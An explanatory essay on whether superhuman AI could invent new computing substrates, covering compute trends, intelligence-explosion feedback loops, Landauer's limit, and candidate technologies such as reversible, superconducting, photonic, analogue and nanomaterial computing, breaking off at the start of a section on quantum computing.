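# Whether Superhuman AI Could Invent New Computing Hardware, and How Fast Hardware Could Feed an Intelligence Explosion

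## How better chips and better AI could reinforce each other

Faster chips let companies train more capable AI models, which may then help design even faster chips. Chip designers already use AI in their work.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better chips already power better chip design tools. But people have always done most of the designing, and the supply of good engineers grows slowly. If AI systems took over that work, the number of "engineers" would grow with the supply of chips, and chip design could speed up a great deal. Chan and colleagues use the term *intelligence explosion* for the extreme case, in which AI-driven improvement of AI compresses years of progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because a new program can be used almost at once, while new hardware typically requires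 years of manufacturing and construction.

An AI far above human ability might go beyond refining the silicon transistor and find a different physical basis for computing, such as light or the quantum behavior of single atoms. Physicists already work on both. How much such an invention would help AI depends on how AI uses computing power.

### What AI uses compute for

In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation that chips carry out. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, such as 3.7 × 0.2. Developers of large language models use compute in three ways.

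AI developers use compute for training, inference, and experiments. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them over trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, until the model predicts text well. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Inference is the use of a trained model to answer questions or work on tasks, and it requires compute every time. Experiments, which outsiders notice least, include testing ideas at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models that are never released to the public.

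OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The training run that produces the finished model takes a small share of R&D compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put that share at 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. They found shares of 12.3% and 22.6% for Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. Still, a company that suddenly got twice as many chips would have many uses for them besides a bigger training run.

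So far, more compute has meant more capable systems. The most systematic evidence comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which separates the effect of training compute from the effects of release date and developer across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Tenfold more compute multiplied the odds of a right answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of the differences in performance, and the training compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period.

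The relation is weaker away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the variation, and some teams got far more out of small models than others. The final training run is also a poor guide to the total compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

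*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar answer using a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. Within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The paper's theoretical model implies that if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would too.

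Better software also gets more out of the same chips. Researchers often combine hardware and software improvements into one quantity, effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the "compute efficiency gain", the factor by which new software cuts the compute needed for a given capability. If new methods reach last year's capability with a third of the compute, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with last year's methods.

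Multiplying hardware gains by software gains treats the two as independent, and they may not be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the type of network used in present language models, with the older type it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. They estimate that two innovations whose benefit grows with scale account for 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured logarithmically. This estimate extrapolates a long way, from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP up to 10²³. If it holds, much of what looks like software progress depended on bigger computers, and hardware matters more to AI than the simple multiplication suggests.

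### I. J. Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, is the classic statement of the feedback between machines and their designers. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could presumably design a better one still. Good concluded that the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

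By "machine", Good meant the whole apparatus, though recent discussion mostly takes the word to mean a program. His essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) proposed teaching an intelligent machine its own construction and then asking it for "a far more economical and larger machine". In 1965 he remarked that a machine unwilling to design its own replacement could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. He liked cryogenic (very cold) electronics for their low power consumption, and he thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. He also left room for a new physical basis for computing, asking of later machines, which other machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

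Good's argument leaves out the time needed to build a better machine after designing it. This hardly matters for a program that can be copied in minutes, but if a machine needs a new kind of component, construction could take up most of the time. Good also assumed that each improvement would leave the next one within reach, which is an empirical question. His predictions are another reason for some caution. In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century.

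### Who makes AI chips

Building an AI chip takes several companies in several countries. Nvidia, in the United States, designs the graphics processors (GPUs) that do much of the world's AI computing, and Google and Amazon also design AI chips. None of these firms manufactures its own processors, so they rely mainly on TSMC in Taiwan, which runs the most advanced chip factories, or fabs. The fabs depend on toolmakers, especially ASML in the Netherlands, whose machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. American and Japanese firms supply many of the other tools. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Finally, advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit.

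Any step in this chain can hold up the rest. Venkat Somala, in a data insight for Epoch AI (2026), identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processors, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. If an AI had doubled TSMC's processor output that year, it would have added little compute, because there would not have been enough memory for the extra processors.

### Three feedback loops

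Good's single feedback loop spans this whole industry. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, divides that loop into three according to what AI improves.

In the **software loop**, AI improves AI software, which yields better AI, while the chips stay the same. For instance, AI would take over the job of an OpenAI researcher who thinks of a change to the training method, tries it on a small model and keeps it if the results improve.

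In the **chip technology loop**, AI improves chips, so the same factories produce more compute. AI would do the work of the Nvidia engineers who decide how to arrange arithmetic units and memory on a processor, and of the researchers at TSMC and ASML.

In the **chip production loop**, AI and robots build more chips and more chip factories. They do physical jobs, such as installing machines in a new fab. In the full version of the loop, they do every job in the supply chain, starting with mining the raw materials.

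The feedback loops run at different speeds. Forethought estimates that the main delay in the software loop is about three months, the time it takes to train a leading model. Fitting new chip technology into fabs and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a fab takes years. Forethought expects AI to take over the work in the same order, from the fastest loop to the slowest, because software research is entirely digital and has ample data, whereas robotics has advanced slowly.

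Growth in compute can come from more hardware or better hardware, and the two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a standard AI processor) at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Over the same period, the company's power capacity grew nine- to tenfold, from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, so compute per watt slightly less than doubled. The split is rough because the power figures are rounded and Epoch AI's estimates rely on them, but most of the growth clearly came from installing more hardware, and a smaller part from better hardware.

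For the loop to continue, more compute must also lead to better AI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that doubling compute doubles the number of copies of a model that can run, and also allows a smarter model to be trained. Under full automation, those copies would be the research staff, and Chan and colleagues estimate how much work they could do. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day, and models in one benchmark of AI research tasks produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researcher-days of work per day, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert researcher would need about as much compute to run as today's models, and no such model existed when they made it.

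A cruder version of the hardware loop is already running, without AI doing any of the engineering. Companies sell AI services and spend the revenue on chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading developers have increased their compute three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. Higher spending alone cannot sustain this growth indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and argues that building data centres still faster would require dramatic economic changes. This makes better chips more valuable, because they provide more compute per dollar and per watt.

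### Having the idea and having the compute

Some better chips arrange familiar parts in new ways, while others would rely on new physics, and this difference affects how quickly they arrive. A *computing substrate* is the set of physical devices and effects that store and process information. Almost all present computers use the same substrate, the silicon transistor technology known as CMOS. An *architecture* is the way designers arrange a substrate's devices into a processor. A general-purpose CPU, a GPU and a custom AI chip are three different architectures built in CMOS.

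Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* lists relays, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very-large-scale integrated circuits as successive computing technologies. By the definitions just given, the substrate changed only twice in that series, from relays (mechanical switches) to vacuum tubes and from tubes to transistors. Integrated circuits put many transistors on one piece of silicon, which was an advance in manufacturing that kept the same kind of device. Existing fabs can often produce a new architecture right away, as Forethought notes of chip designs like Nvidia's. An improvement to ASML's printing machines has no effect until someone builds and installs the new machines. A new substrate may also need new materials, new tools and possibly new kinds of factories.

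Whether an AI could think of a new computing substrate is a separate question from how soon the idea would add to the compute that AI uses, though people often confuse the two. If an AI produced a correct design for a superior device today, the world would have no more compute tomorrow. An AI could also add a great deal of compute without discovering any new physics, by helping existing fabs waste fewer chips.

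A hardware invention can be divided into three stages: the *concept*, an idea worked out on paper; the *working device*, a laboratory demonstration that the idea holds in real materials; and the *mass-produced part*, the device as factories make it, reliably and in quantity. AI may speed up these stages by very different amounts, because a concept takes mostly thought, while a working device takes experiments and a mass-produced part takes tools, suppliers and plants. Forethought's chip technology loop covers only the thinking, and Forethought acknowledges that hardware research depends on physical experiments.

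The transistor went through all three stages. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on the concept in the mid-1920s, and John Bardeen and Walter Brattain had a working device, of a somewhat different design, at Bell Labs in December 1947. The invention didn't add noticeably to anyone's computing power until manufacturers mass-produced transistors in the 1950s.

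## What counts as a new computing substrate, and how much better it could be

When transistors replaced vacuum tubes, computers got a new kind of switch but kept the same basic design, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from a memory. A program could give the same answers on either kind of machine. Most of the hardware that people now propose for AI differs from earlier computers in less clear-cut ways.

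### Substrate, architecture and model of computation

Besides a substrate and an architecture, every computer has a *model of computation*, which is the set of elementary steps it can take and the kind of state those steps act on. Nearly all computers today apply logical operations to bits. An analogue computer adds and multiplies continuous quantities, such as electric currents. A quantum computer applies operations to qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. An invention may change the substrate, the architecture or the model of computation without changing the other two.

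| Machine | Substrate | Architecture | Model of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Silicon transistors, as before | New: thousands of small arithmetic units | Logic on bits, as before |
| Custom AI chip | Silicon transistors, as before | New: large grids of multipliers | Logic on bits, as before |
| Stacked silicon | Silicon transistors, as before | New: layers of logic and memory | Logic on bits, as before |
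| Carbon nanotube processor | New | Can stay the same | Logic on bits, as before |
| Optical chip | New for some steps, silicon for the rest | New | Usually analogue |
| Quantum computer | Several rivals | New | New |

Stacking layers of silicon doesn't create a new substrate, because the layers contain the same kind of transistor. It is still a hard case, since building the layers on top of one another takes new manufacturing methods and the gain can be large. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year roadmap by researchers from universities and chip companies, counts dense vertical integration among the main routes to AI that is 1,000 times more efficient. An optical chip is a hybrid in which light does the multiplications, while silicon circuits store the results and handle most other operations. "Quantum computer" names a model of computation, and physicists are trying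 several substrates for it, including superconducting circuits, single atoms and electrons in silicon.

Estimates of how much hardware could improve often use a different boundary. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines the present paradigm by five features: digital logic, states based on electric charge, mostly irreversible operations, memory separate from logic, and no engineered nanomaterials. A silicon chip that computes inside its own memory falls outside this paradigm even if an existing fab could make it, so hardware beyond the present paradigm is not always a new substrate.

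### Landauer's limit

How far computing hardware is from its physical limits is usually measured by the energy each operation uses. Power supply and heat removal limit how many chips a data centre can run, and physics sets a minimum energy for at least one kind of operation.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information must release heat. A memory cell that may contain either a 0 or a 1 has two possible physical states. Erasing the bit means forcing the cell into one of them, say 0, whatever it contained before. At the microscopic level, physical laws never merge two states into one, so the lost distinction has to turn up somewhere else, as added disorder in the surroundings. The minimum heat is

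k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, would pay for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer tested the principle in 2014 with a microscopic particle in a fluid. A feedback system created two wells in which the particle could sit, so that its position stored one bit. When they erased the bit slowly, the work required approached k × T × ln 2. When they moved the particle in a similar way without reducing the number of possible states, they could do it reversibly. The unavoidable work therefore came from losing information, since moving the particle could take almost no work.

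### How far present chips are from the limit

Nvidia says that a data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, its 2026 generation of AI chips, can perform 7 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on 8-bit numbers, using 100 megawatts of power. That works out to 143 femtojoules (1.43 × 10⁻¹³ joules) per FLOP. For Blackwell Ultra, the previous generation, Nvidia lists up to 1,400 watts and 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP per second, or 280 femtojoules per FLOP for the chip alone. Both figures are best cases, since real workloads rarely keep every arithmetic unit busy.

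Comparing a FLOP with Landauer's limit requires an assumption about how many bits it erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, assumes ten. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits, and Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps. The minimum would then be 2.87 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per FLOP, and Rubin uses about five million times as much. Other assumptions give other gaps:

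| Bits erased per FLOP | Minimum energy per FLOP | Rubin's energy as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 5,000,000 |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | 50 |

Ten erasures per FLOP is optimistic for ordinary circuits. The simple 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues start from has 16 AND gates, each of which produces an intermediate bit that the next calculation overwrites. An 8-bit multiplier of the same kind would have 64. To get down to ten erasures, a circuit would have to compute most intermediate results without erasing them, which ordinary logic does not do. A million, however, looks far too high. A reader commenting on the forum post *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* calculated that a gap of only three orders of magnitude for a games console would imply roughly a million erasures per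 FLOP, and questioned whether that could be right.

A working computer would also have to stay well above the limit, because at room temperature a bit protected by so little energy would constantly flip by accident. Ho and colleagues think storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times more energy.

### How much better silicon could become

Silicon will run into practical limits long before it reaches Landauer's. Ho and colleagues estimated these limits by adding up two costs, the energy to switch the transistors and the energy to charge the wires between them:

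energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

For each quantity, they chose a range from good to barely possible. For example, an optimal chip might switch 30 to 3,000 transistors per 4-bit operation and run at 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with roughly 0.7 today. They then drew many random combinations from these ranges.

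The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times better than Nvidia's H100. One standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. Judging by the midpoints of their ranges, the wires would use about four times as much energy as the transistors. Capacitance per metre of wire has hardly changed in more than a decade, and shrinking the transistors helps mainly by making the wires shorter. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates that this shrinking will end at or before the point where a transistor's key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, the width of a few atoms.

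Chips released since the estimate are only slightly closer to the limit. At 16-bit precision, a Rubin data centre performs 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for an H100 chip alone. This somewhat understates Rubin's improvement, because its figure covers the whole data centre. But much of the recent progress in AI chips has come from calculating with shorter numbers, which can't continue much below 4 bits. Converted to 16-bit operations, the limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 180 times better than Rubin.

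The semiconductor industry's roadmap stops well short of the limit calculated by Ho and colleagues. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), the roadmap projects that the energy of a typical logic signal will level off at about 0.2 femtojoules around 2030. At the limit, an entire 4-bit operation, which involves at least dozens of signals, would use about the same energy.

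Forethought combines these estimates into a range for the chip technology loop, from about 2 orders of magnitude within the present paradigm to about 6 in total if hardware approaches Landauer's limit. The lower figure comes directly from Ho and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for their estimate. The higher figure assumes ten erasures per FLOP and starts from about 10¹³ FLOP per joule today. With 100 erasures per FLOP, it would be closer to 5.

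Forethought also estimates about 12 orders of magnitude of room for improvement in software, and about 5 from building more chips on Earth. The second estimate assumes that AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold and that solar power expands the world's energy supply 3,000-fold. If capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has recently, Forethought expects six orders of magnitude from chip technology, a factor of a million, to raise capability by about two jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

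All of this concerns energy use, not the price of chips. When Ho and colleagues wrote, an H100 sold for about $30,000, and five years of electricity cost about $3,000. A chip that sold for the same price but used no power would have cut the total cost of buying and running it over those five years by only 9%. Cheaper manufacturing could give AI companies more compute per dollar without saving any energy per FLOP. Energy efficiency matters most when the power supply is the constraint, or once chips have become cheap.

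### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits, so a computer that erases none could avoid it. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, and a 0 isn't enough to work out which input produced it. The Toffoli gate loses no information. It has three inputs and three outputs, leaves the first two bits unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Anyone who knows the outputs can work out the inputs, and a circuit made of Toffoli gates can compute anything that an ordinary logic circuit can. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that there is no fundamental lower bound on the energy that such gates lose as heat.

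A reversible computer can't simply delete its intermediate results, and keeping them all would fill its memory. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found the standard solution, which is to copy the final answer and then run the whole calculation backwards so that every intermediate result returns to its starting value. In its simplest form, this doubles the number of steps. Saving memory too requires running parts of the calculation forwards and backwards repeatedly, which takes even more steps.

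Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit avoids wasting it in other ways. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, sets out the arithmetic. In an ordinary chip, a transistor connects a wire directly to the full supply voltage, and each charging wastes

½ × C × V²

as heat, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. Slowing the chip down does not change this. In an *adiabatic* circuit the supply voltage itself rises gradually, over a time T, and the loss is

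(R × C / T) × C × V²,

where R is the resistance of the path. If the ramp lasts 20 times as long as R × C, the circuit loses a tenth as much as an ordinary one; if it lasts 40 times as long, a twentieth. When the voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply for reuse. Real circuits have two further losses, a fixed one and a leakage that grows with T, so beyond a certain point going slower wastes energy again.

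Adiabatic chips need reversible logic in practice, even though ordinary silicon still switches at energies about a million times above Landauer's limit. Thornton explains that charge can flow back into the supply only along a conducting path, and once a circuit has erased a bit, no such path exists. The wire then has to discharge fully, which dissipates far more energy than the minimum Landauer calculated.

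Saving this energy requires running the chip more slowly. Thornton estimates that operating at a tenth of the speed cuts the energy per operation to roughly a tenth. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the British start-up Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use by a factor of four. She evidently meant energy per second, because at half speed each operation takes half as much energy and the chip performs half as many operations per second. Two chips running at half speed can therefore do the work of one at full speed on half the power.

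Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the price of chips. At the 2023 prices quoted above, one H100 and its electricity cost $33,000 over five years. Two half-speed chips, each priced the same as an H100, would do the same work but cost $60,000, plus $1,500 for electricity. Cutting the energy per operation 100-fold would take about 100 times as many chips. Reversible computing makes sense when power is scarce and chips are cheap, but in 2026 AI companies are short of both power and chips. If an AI found a much cheaper way to make chips, reversible computing would become more attractive.

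The circuits are also bigger and harder to design. Most adiabatic designs carry every signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. They also need several synchronised voltage ramps, which another circuit has to generate without wasting the energy saved. Engineers still draw most adiabatic circuits by hand. Thornton found no automatic tool that minimised energy, so he built RENESIS, a program that converts ordinary circuits into adiabatic ones. He does not expect general-purpose reversible processors, but sees a use for reversible circuits in repetitive arithmetic, including in AI chips.

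In 1984, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended reversible logic as a way to save energy. About a dozen research programmes have since made adiabatic test chips in CMOS. Sandia National Laboratories made one of these chips, based on a family of circuits that it describes as perfectly adiabatic.

The most advanced recent example is Ice River, a chip Vaire tested in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Michael Frank of Vaire calls it the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip energy-recycling power supply. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder circuit at 500 megahertz. If this is the ratio of ordinary to actual energy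 use, the saving is 29%, close to the Science News figure. A simple array of capacitors did better, with a factor of 1.77.

These results are much more modest than the theory allows. In May, Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Vaire expected to halve the electricity needed for many computations and that nobody outside the company had verified its tests. Ice River contained only simple logic, such as adders and shift registers. Earley told eeNews Europe that this logic was unoptimised and that the second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area. All the devices on Ice River are conventional silicon transistors, so under the definitions used here the chip is a new kind of circuit on the old substrate.

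### Superconducting logic

Adiabatic circuits work even better in superconductors, which carry current without resistance at very low temperatures. These superconducting circuits switch using Josephson junctions, each a thin barrier between two superconductors. In an adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron, the direction of a small circulating current represents a 0 or a 1, and a slowly changing drive current sets that direction. Despite the word "quantum" in their name, these circuits perform conventional logic on ordinary bits.

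*Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that lost only 24 × k × T of energy per junction. At 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, that is 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, about half of Landauer's limit at room temperature. The limit is proportional to temperature, so the adder's loss was still about 35 times the limit at 4.2 kelvin.

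Cooling does not avoid the limit either. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 4.2 kelvin, which exactly cancels the benefit of the lower limit at that temperature. Real refrigerators need several hundred joules or more. Assuming 1,000 joules, each junction in the adder used 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules including refrigeration, which is still over 100 times less than the 0.2 femtojoules that the industry expects for a silicon logic signal.

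Scale is the main obstacle. In 2020, Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University presented MANA, a 4-bit microprocessor with more than 20,000 Josephson junctions, while Blackwell Ultra has 208 billion transistors. The junctions and their wiring are much larger than transistors, and no dense, cheap memory works at these temperatures. The processor would have to fetch an AI model's parameters from warm memory chips, which would use up much of the saving.

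### Light and analogue memory

AI is unusually well suited to specialized hardware because so much of its computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Photonic chips and analogue in-memory chips both use physical effects to do this multiplication.

In a photonic chip, the brightness or phase of a light beam represents a number. Passing the beam through a component that dims it by a set fraction multiplies the number by that fraction, and a detector that collects several beams adds up the results. The light loses little energy on the way. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, the American company Lightmatter reported a photonic processor that ran standard image models and language models, including BERT. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. That is about 1,200 femtojoules per operation, more than the roughly 700 an H100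 needs at its peak.

Most of the energy in an optical computer goes to the lasers and to the electronic circuits that convert digital numbers into light and the detected light back into digital numbers. Optical components are also many times larger than transistors, since they cannot be much smaller than the wavelength of the light they guide. Light has a more immediate use in carrying data between chips, and Chen and colleagues list photonic connections among the main directions for AI hardware.

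An analogue in-memory chip stores a model's parameters as the electrical conductance of tiny memory elements arranged in a grid. When a voltage is applied to an element, the resulting current is the voltage multiplied by the conductance. The currents from each column add up in a shared wire, so the chip multiplies and adds without moving the parameters. In 2023, IBM researchers reported on a speech-recognition chip with 35 million such elements that reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, or about 81 femtojoules per operation. That is close to Blackwell Ultra's 93 femtojoules for 4-bit numbers, although IBM's chip was made with an older manufacturing process.

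But analogue values are imprecise, because they pick up noise and the conductance of IBM's elements drifts over time. As with light, converting between analogue and digital signals takes energy and space. Capacity is also a problem, since a model with 70 billion parameters would fill 2,000 of these chips even with one element per parameter. Training is harder than inference because it changes the parameters constantly, and rewriting the elements is slow and wears them out.

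### Thermodynamic computing

Thermodynamic computers compute with the random thermal fluctuations that conventional chips use energy to suppress. Engineers build a circuit whose random motion settles into a chosen probability distribution, then read its state repeatedly. This suits problems that need random samples, such as generating images, and some problems in linear algebra.

Normal Computing, an American start-up, built a prototype from eight coupled electrical oscillators on a circuit board and used it to draw random samples and invert small matrices. In 2025 Extropic, another American start-up, estimated that chips based on its design could match GPUs on a simple image-generation benchmark with about one ten-thousandth of the energy. Extropic based the estimate on a model of the proposed hardware rather than a chip that ran the benchmark, and the benchmark's images are far simpler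 than those that commercial systems produce. Nobody has shown that a large language model could run well on such a machine. Present models would probably need a redesign, so both the hardware and the new AI methods would have to work.

### Carbon nanotubes and two-dimensional materials

A less radical idea is to keep the transistor and replace the silicon in it. Candidates include carbon nanotubes, which are cylinders of carbon about a nanometre wide, and two-dimensional materials such as molybdenum disulphide, which are sheets a few atoms thick. A transistor controls current best when its channel is very thin, but silicon that thin conducts poorly. These materials still conduct well, so they could allow smaller transistors that work at lower voltages. Existing architectures and software would still work.

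In 2019, researchers at MIT and the chip company Analog Devices built a 16-bit microprocessor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors and ran a program on it that printed a greeting. In 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a 32-bit processor with 5,900 transistors made from molybdenum disulphide, a two-dimensional material. It ran at about a kilohertz. That same year, a team at Pennsylvania State University combined two such materials in a simple computer that reached 25 kilohertz. The H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, about 70,000 times faster than the Penn State computer.

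Transistors made from carbon nanotubes or two-dimensional sheets work, but no one has solved how to make billions that behave alike. Any batch of nanotubes contains some that conduct like metal and never switch off. Manufacturers would have to remove nearly all of these and line up the rest densely. Two-dimensional sheets are hard to grow without defects and hard to connect to metal wires.

The wires also limit the gain. Ho and colleagues estimate that they account for about four fifths of the energy used by an optimal silicon chip, so a transistor that used no energy to switch would make such a chip only about a quarter more energy-efficient. Lowering the voltage would help more, because the energy used in the wires falls with the square of the voltage. Halving the voltage would cut that energy to a quarter.

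### Molecular mechanical logic

The boldest of these proposals replaces electronics with moving parts. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described computers made of molecular rods that slide past one another in a rigid, diamond-like frame. A rod's position represents a bit. Knobs on one rod either block another rod or let it pass, forming a logic gate. Because the parts can move slowly and smoothly, the logic can run almost reversibly. Drexler calculated that such a computer could execute on the order of 10¹⁶ instructions per joule.

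Nobody has built a single gate of this kind. Building one would require placing atoms one by one in rigid three-dimensional structures, quickly and with hardly any errors, and chemists have no way to do this. Drexler's figures for friction and reliability come from theory and simulation. After more than thirty years, the idea is still at the concept stage, whereas all the other candidates have at least produced a working device. It is a useful test case for superhuman AI because what's missing is a manufacturing method, which calculation alone might not supply.

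### Why speeding up one part is not enough

Several of these devices improve only one kind of operation, usually multiplication. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how little this may achieve. If an invention makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

Suppose multiplying tables of numbers takes 90% of the time in a training run, and an optical chip does it 10 times faster. The run then takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so it is 5.3 times faster. A chip that multiplied 1,000 times faster would make the run only 9.9 times faster. The total speedup stays below 10 times however fast the multiplications become, because the other steps still take 10% of the original time.

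The same formula works for energy, and with real figures the gain from improving only the arithmetic is even smaller. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules for the arithmetic in a 16-bit operation, as an illustrative value. The whole H100 uses about 700 femtojoules per operation, and the other 550 go mainly to moving data, control circuits and leakage. If the arithmetic used no energy, the total would fall from 700 to 550, a 27% improvement in efficiency. If everything else became ten times more efficient and the arithmetic stayed the same, the total would fall to 205, a 3.4-fold improvement.

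Moving data takes a lot of energy because of the distance it travels. Ho and colleagues put the energy for reading one bit from a separate memory chip at about 5,000 femtojoules, so fetching a single 8-bit number takes as much energy as some 270 16-bit operations. AI chips are still practical because they use each number many times before fetching the next. Chen and colleagues write that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a similar point from Nvidia, that adding more arithmetic capacity to a GPU is not enough.

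A new substrate for arithmetic would therefore need a new kind of memory, and new connections between memory and arithmetic, to deliver most of its promise. Chen and colleagues hope AI will become 1,000 times more energy-efficient, which would require the parts that nobody improves to use at most a thousandth of the energy that AI uses now.

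## What quantum computers would and would not speed up in AI

Most of the devices described so far would do the same calculations as a GPU with less energy, whereas a quantum computer would do different ones. Each of its operations takes much longer than one on an ordinary chip, but for a few kinds of problems it needs so many fewer operations that it could still finish first. Its value to AI depends on whether training and running models involves those kinds of problems.

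### Qubits and interference

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, and the square of each amplitude's size gives the probability of measuring that result. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so two routes to the same result can cancel. One common operation turns a 0 into the amplitudes (0.71, 0.71) and a 1 into (0.71, −0.71). If it is applied once to a 0, a measurement gives 0 or 1 at random, like a coin toss. A second coin toss would still be random, but applying the operation twice before measuring always gives 0, because the routes to 1 contribute +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, while the routes to 0 reinforce each other. This effect is called interference.

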